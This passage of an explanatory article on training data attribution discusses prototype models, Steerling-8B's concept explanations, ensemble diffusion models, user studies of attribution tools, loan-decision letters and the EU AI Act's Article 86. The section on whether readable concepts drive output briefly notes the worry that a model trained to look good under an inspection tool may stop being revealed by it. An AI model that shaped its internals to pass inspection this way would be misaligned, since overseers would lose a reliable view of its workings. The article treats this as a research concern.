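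The prototypes work much better when the model is trained with them from the start. When Ley and colleagues added them to a finished model and trained it further, the same similarity reached only 0.47, so a company can't easily convert a model it already has. Models trained with prototypes from scratch had an average accuracy on standard benchmarks at most 2.5 percentage points lower than matching ordinary models.

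To connect prototypes to training data, a program reads through the data and records which passages activate each prototype most. The split of a score into prototypes is exact, but the link from a prototype to its passages is only resemblance. Every batch of training text could change a prototype's parameters, so the passages closest to it at the end of training may not be the ones that shaped it. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) presents the result as an answer to which training samples a model relies on, which is a stronger claim than resemblance supports. The same problem arose with the texts that most activate a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

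Many of the passages would also make uninformative explanations. Of the 16,384 prototypes in the largest model, more than half deal with word forms and grammar, and only about 7% with medicine and biology. If a medical answer contains a plural, part of its explanation may be unrelated sentences that also contain plurals.

Ley and colleagues also use the prototypes to estimate influence. Calculating an influence function requires inverting the curvature, and small errors in the curvature become large errors in the estimate when some directions are far more curved than others. The clustering penalties reduce this imbalance among the prototypes. One measure of the imbalance, based on how often prototypes occur together, fell from about 62 million to 456. Limiting the calculation to the prototypes also makes it about 500 times faster than comparing full gradients. But the derivation treats each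 token's similarities to the prototypes as fixed, so it leaves out how a training example changes the network that produces those similarities.

### Steerling-8B: named concepts and similar documents

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which uses named concepts in place of prototypes. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's researchers had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained an annotator to label the whole pretraining collection with these concepts. Steerling's hidden state is the sum of three parts: the named concepts, about 100,000 "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual. As in PRISM, each token's score splits exactly among these parts.

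For example, when a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, Steerling warned about the risk. The named concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". Steerling also displayed three training passages about investment risk, each with a similarity of 0.96.

A separate process, which has no part in producing the answer, finds those passages. The system averages Steerling's hidden states over a stretch of the answer, and a small network converts the average into the format of an index of 11 billion training passages. The system then returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity. This is embedding search, and the researchers don't present it as evidence of cause. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), goes further and says that Steerling can trace its output to the training data that "drove"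 it, which the method doesn't support.

Guide Labs' researchers argue that such a search is meaningful if it compares texts as the model itself represents them. But a different model produced the index, so even the claim of similarity depends on the translation between the two models' representations. The researchers searched the index for 1,000 of its own passages, and 96.8% of them appeared in their own top ten results. This shows that compressing the index did little damage, but it doesn't test the translation or whether the retrieved passages affected any answer.

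### Does a readable concept drive the output?

A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training the model's concepts to match labels, as Guide Labs does, could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. People in AI safety have long worried that if developers train a model to look good under an inspection tool, the tool may stop revealing what they wanted to inspect.

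In Steerling's last step, the concepts are part of the calculation, and changing one changes the scores by a known amount. Taken literally, the objection therefore fails for this step, though it can hold for a probe added after training, which can detect information that the model never uses. The objection is stronger when applied to what the concepts contain. Guide Labs' researchers give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Readers would see the concept's correct contribution to the score under a misleading name.

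These explanations also leave out why the network activates a concept. Suppose a model of this kind assesses loan applications, and its network has learned to treat self-employed people as bad applicants. The network might activate a concept called "financial risk" for self-employed applicants, which then lowers their approval scores. The explanation would correctly attribute a refusal to "financial risk", but it would not show the applicant why the network activated that concept.

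Guide Labs has published several relevant tests, all of which it ran itself. In its announcement, it reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts rather than the residual. This figure includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share from concepts with readable names could be much smaller.

In another test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. People also rated the names against words typical of the passages carrying each label, giving the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This second result covers only 34 concepts and is about the labelled text, so it can't show what the concepts came to represent inside the model.

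The most direct test is steering, which Guide Labs' researchers first tried at the end of pretraining. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers pushed, a problem they connect with rarer concepts. They then trained the model further, partly on examples that taught it to respond to steering. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
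|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the output was considerably worse. The improvement in the last row is useful for controlling the model, but it is weak evidence that the same concepts produce its ordinary answers, because Guide Labs trained the model to respond to these directions.

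How much the design reduces performance is also hard to judge from the released model. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, but those models were trained on different data and with more computing power. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, Guide Labs' researchers found that adding concepts only slightly changed how quickly models improved with more computing power.

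### Switching off a training image

Leave-one-out retraining shows what a model would have produced without a particular source, but it requires training a new model for every source. A list of neighbours or concepts doesn't show this. Zheng Dai and David Gifford designed image generators that can show it without retraining.

Their generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. Each generator is an *ensemble*, a group of models that produce the picture together. The members train on different but overlapping parts of the data, so for every training image there are some members that never saw it. Here is how that might look with four members, A to D, and six images:

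| Image | Members trained on it | Members left when it is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, D | B, C |
| 4 | B, C | A, D |
| 5 | B, D | A, C |
| 6 | C, D | A, B |

To see what the generator would do without image 1, a researcher switches off A and B and runs C and D from the same noise. Nothing in the new picture can come from image 1, because neither C nor D trained on it. This is a stronger guarantee than any influence estimate gives, and it covers the whole network instead of only its last step. With 20 members, ten of them trained on each image, there are 184,756 possible combinations, so even a large dataset could have a different one for every image.

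The comparison isn't quite the same as retraining without the image, though. Switching off A and B leaves a smaller ensemble and changes the weight of other images. For example, only half of the original members trained on image 6, but all of the remaining ones did. These side effects may cause some of the difference between the two pictures, so it helps to compare that difference with those made by switching off other combinations of members.

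The same method can remove the influence of a person's or an artist's images, provided that some members were trained on none of them. The developer has to plan for this before training, because if an artist's works are spread across all the members, removing their influence means switching off the whole generator.

In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Dai and Gifford used 24 such ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, to measure the effect of removing single images, people or artists. They found that individual influence shrinks as the dataset grows. This *attribution decay* makes sense if a larger dataset usually contains more substitutes for any one source, like the second copy in the spam filter's training data. Memorised images are the exception, since a generator can still depend heavily on a single one.

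The finding comes from diffusion models with an unusual architecture, and it may not fully apply to ordinary image generators or language models. Combining several models could itself dilute the influence of a single image, because a quirk learned by one model has less effect on the combined output. Still, the general pattern agrees with evidence from other kinds of model. Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage had much influence on a language model's reply, and Feldman and Zhang found strong dependence on single photographs mainly where the network had memorised a rare case.

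For a generator trained on a large collection, an explanation that names one picture as the source will therefore usually be wrong, even if the picture looks very much like the output. The artists' pictures may still matter together when each has only a small effect, since a generator trained on none of them could be very different. To explain an output honestly, one would report how much it changes without the named picture and, if it hardly changes, look for a larger group of images whose removal does matter.

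## Giving data-based explanations to people

An accurate attribution can still be useless to the person who receives it. A developer fixing a loan model can work through a list of 1,200 suspicious training records. An applicant who was refused a loan can do little with that list and probably shouldn't see it, because it describes other people's finances.

### What different readers need

A developer wants to know which training data to remove, relabel or add. The explanation can be long and technical, and even an uncertain lead is useful, because the developer can test it by retraining.

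An auditor must be able to check the explanation without trusting the company that wrote it. Attribution methods often disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore ask the company to choose its method before seeing any results, and to share the results of every method it tried.

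A person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether it rested on a mistake and how to challenge it.

A creator may want to know whether a developer trained on their work, whether an output copies it, or whether the work influenced the output. Each question needs different evidence. Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* reported in June 2026 that artists can search some datasets for their songs. But a note beside the search tool says that AI companies may leave out some of a dataset's works when they train, so finding a song in a dataset doesn't prove that a company used it.

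Comparing an output with existing songs can reveal copied fragments, whichever system produced the output. Barnett, Pardo and Flores García (2024) point out in *Exploring Musical Roots* that people who generate music may copy an artist without knowing it, so they could use the comparison too. But the comparison can't show that a song influenced the output.

Influence scores can fail to explain a particular output. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), the same training tracks can rank at the top for different outputs, so a high score may reflect the scoring method rather than the output. Royalties based on such scores would go to the same few musicians whatever people generated.

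*ARIA* (2026) proposes checks that flag this fault. On a model that researchers could retrain to measure influence, the checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. *ARIA* also breaks an attribution down by musical aspect, which matters to creators because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. However, single works usually have little influence on a model trained on a large collection, so an honest explanation to a creator will often concern a group of works.

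### What developers ask for

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) asked people who work with machine learning what they would want from these methods. The study began with interviews of ten people in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used a model generally had little interest in its training data. Developers saw the data as their main way to improve a model, and often blamed errors on problems such as missing or wrong labels.

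The researchers then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Each used a mock-up of a debugging tool to examine one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure the model's behaviour and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

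People chose to see ten examples 64% of the time, and nobody chose fewer than three. Their choices of change were split between extra weight (39%), removal (38%) and relabelling (23%), and the differences weren't statistically significant. Much research on attribution estimates how removing a single example would change the loss, but nobody chose that combination. People tended to pick the change that fitted their own theory of the error. For example, those who thought the training data weren't varied enough often wanted to add more.

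Developers who preferred ten examples may have wanted as many as possible, since the tool stopped at ten. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. More importantly, nobody had to repair a model, so the study shows what developers like but not what helps them find faults.

### Improving a model with a dashboard

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) measured performance in *EXMOS*. They gave 70 health-care workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes, trained on the records of 768 women. Participants could drop variables, exclude patients with extreme values or let a program correct problems in the data. They could retrain the model as often as they liked.

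The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three dashboards. One described the training data, including unusual values and an overall quality score. Another described the model, including its most important variables. The third combined the two.

| Dashboard | People | Share who improved the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25 | 59.25% |
| Model | 27 | 40% |
| Both | 18 | 88.8% |

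People with the combined dashboard were significantly more accurate than either of the other groups, though they found the task more demanding. The difference between the other two groups wasn't significant, and even its direction is doubtful, because the paper may have swapped the two groups somewhere. No whole number of people is 59.25% of 25, but 16 out of 27 is about 59.25%, and 10 out of 25 is exactly 40%.

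The three groups scored about the same on a test of how well they understood the system, and gave similar ratings of their own understanding and trust. In separate interviews with 30 other health-care workers, 14 thought that information about the data made the system easier to understand after a change, but the test results don't support this.

Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how much any of the dashboards helped. Participants could also try many settings and keep the best score, so some improvements may have been luck. The researchers excluded 22 of the original 92 people for leaving questions unanswered or tasks unfinished, and the combined group ended up the smallest. If that group's harder dashboard put more people off, those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

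The dashboards also summarised the whole dataset and did not show which records had influenced a particular prediction. The results are therefore some evidence that summaries help people improve a model, but not that showing people training examples helps explain a decision.

### Do examples help people decide?

The most encouraging experiment on examples is *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). People predicted incomes and classified biographies with help from AI models that were right in 62.5% of cases. They were more accurate when the AI's predictions came with examples as explanations than when they worked without AI. If the help had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time for biographies and about 7% for incomes. Explanations based on features of the input had no significant effect. But the experiment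 compared AI help with no AI help, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the examples from that of the predictions.

In *ProtoTEx* (2022), people labelled texts after seeing five training examples linked to the prototypes that most influenced a classifier's prediction. They did better with these examples than with five random ones, but the benefit depended on the classifier's accuracy. People who saw both its predictions and the examples reached 84% accuracy when the classifier was always right, but people did worse than the study's baseline when it was right only half the time.

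Examples can also make errors harder to notice. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people judged a program's readings of handwritten digits, and those who saw examples from the training data rated its mistakes as more correct. An earlier experiment had found the same. This is probably because a badly written 4 looks more like a 9 when it appears next to a similar 9. The examples did not affect people's trust in the program. Trust fell sharply when the share of errors rose from 3% to 30%, then levelled off.

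*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reports a more general null result. Seeing an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but explanations didn't significantly improve that ability.

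All of these experiments used simple prediction or classification tasks, so their results may not apply to someone reading a list of documents behind a chatbot's answer. They do suggest that showing only examples that support an output is risky, because such examples can make a wrong output look right. Also showing examples that count against the output is a sensible precaution, though these experiments don't establish that it works.

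### A bad explanation and a better one

An explanation can show individual training examples or summarise many. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, describes systems that show a typical example close to the case, a selection that covers the whole dataset, or statistics about the training data. The choice should depend on what caused the decision. If a single mislabelled record changed the decision, the explanation should show that record, but if thousands of records each had a small effect, it is better to describe the group, because showing only three of them would mislead people.

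Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant, and the bank searches its training data for similar cases. It could write:

> Our AI refused your loan because of three past customers. The closest match (96%) is Maria K., a self-employed beekeeper from Alton who earned €31,000. We refused her a loan in 2019. The other two were also self-employed, and we refused them too.

This letter presents the applicant's resemblance to three past cases as the cause of the decision. The 96% looks like a measure of certainty, but it measures only similarity. The letter mentions no past cases that helped the applicant, and it doesn't explain whether the decision would have been different without these three cases. It also reveals to a stranger Maria's income and the fact that she was refused.

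A loan model is usually small enough to retrain many times, so the bank could test its explanation first and then write:

> A computer model gave your application 41 points out of 100, and we normally approve applications with at least 50. A member of our staff reviewed the score and refused the loan. Your debts and your self-employment lowered the score most. The model learned from 40,000 past decisions. One office, now closed, had refused 1,080 of its 1,200 self-employed applicants. We trained eight new models without those 1,200 decisions, and they gave you between 51 and 60 points. Eight models trained without 1,200 random decisions gave you between 37 and 45. The closed office's decisions are therefore probably why we refused the loan. Other past decisions helped you: without 300 approvals of self-employed people at our other offices, your score would have been about 36. We don't know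 which individual decisions mattered most, and we can't be certain that the original model would have given you 50 points without the closed office's decisions. You can ask for a new review by someone who won't see the score.

The applicant can now compare the effect with the nine missing points and with the results of the random removals. "Probably" is the right word because the bank tested new models, not the one it used to refuse the loan.

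The bank's developers would also need the 1,200 records. An auditor would need the results of every training run and a list of any other groups the bank tried removing, since a bank that tests enough groups may find one that seems to matter by chance.

Retraining a chatbot without certain documents to see whether its answer changes is usually impractical, so the explanation has to be worded more cautiously. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a tool for finding documents that may support a model's answer, treats a document's high rank as evidence that it supports the answer, not as proof that it caused the answer. A suitable explanation would be: "These documents support the answer. We haven't tested whether the answer would change without them."

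### Protecting the people in the data

Removing Maria's name from the letter might not protect her, because Alton may have only one self-employed beekeeper. The single examples that best explain a decision are often the riskiest to show. Feldman and Zhang found that strong dependence on a single example was typical of rare cases, and people with unusual circumstances are easy to recognise.

Summaries are safer but can still reveal individual records. If the bank writes in one letter that it refused 9 of 10 beekeepers, and in a later one that it refused 10 of 11, anyone who knows which beekeeper applied in between can work out that this person was refused. Rounding the numbers and leaving out small groups reduce this risk.

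The bank could also show an invented applicant who is typical of the group. This can make a pattern easier to understand, but the letter has to state that the person isn't real. The invented case also isn't evidence that any record affected the decision. The bank should give full records only to people who are allowed to see them, such as an auditor with a duty of confidentiality, who can check a suspected error on the applicant's behalf.

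### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

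The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes recruitment, credit assessment, education, and life and health insurance. Article 86 has exceptions and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it's unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article and its date unchanged, but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its model isn't legally high-risk until then, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 requires only that the system be listed in Annex III.

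Under the amended Act, the rules cover high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Article 86 might therefore never require a private bank that keeps its old model to explain a refusal.

The article doesn't mention training data. The first paragraph of the better letter covers the model's role and the main elements of the decision without referring to any past cases. A list of similar applicants wouldn't be an adequate substitute, except perhaps for a nearest-neighbour program, which bases its decision directly on the most similar past cases. Training data can add useful information when the bank has found a faulty record or tested a pattern like the closed office's refusals. An applicant who wants to contest the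 decision would probably find that part of the letter the most useful.
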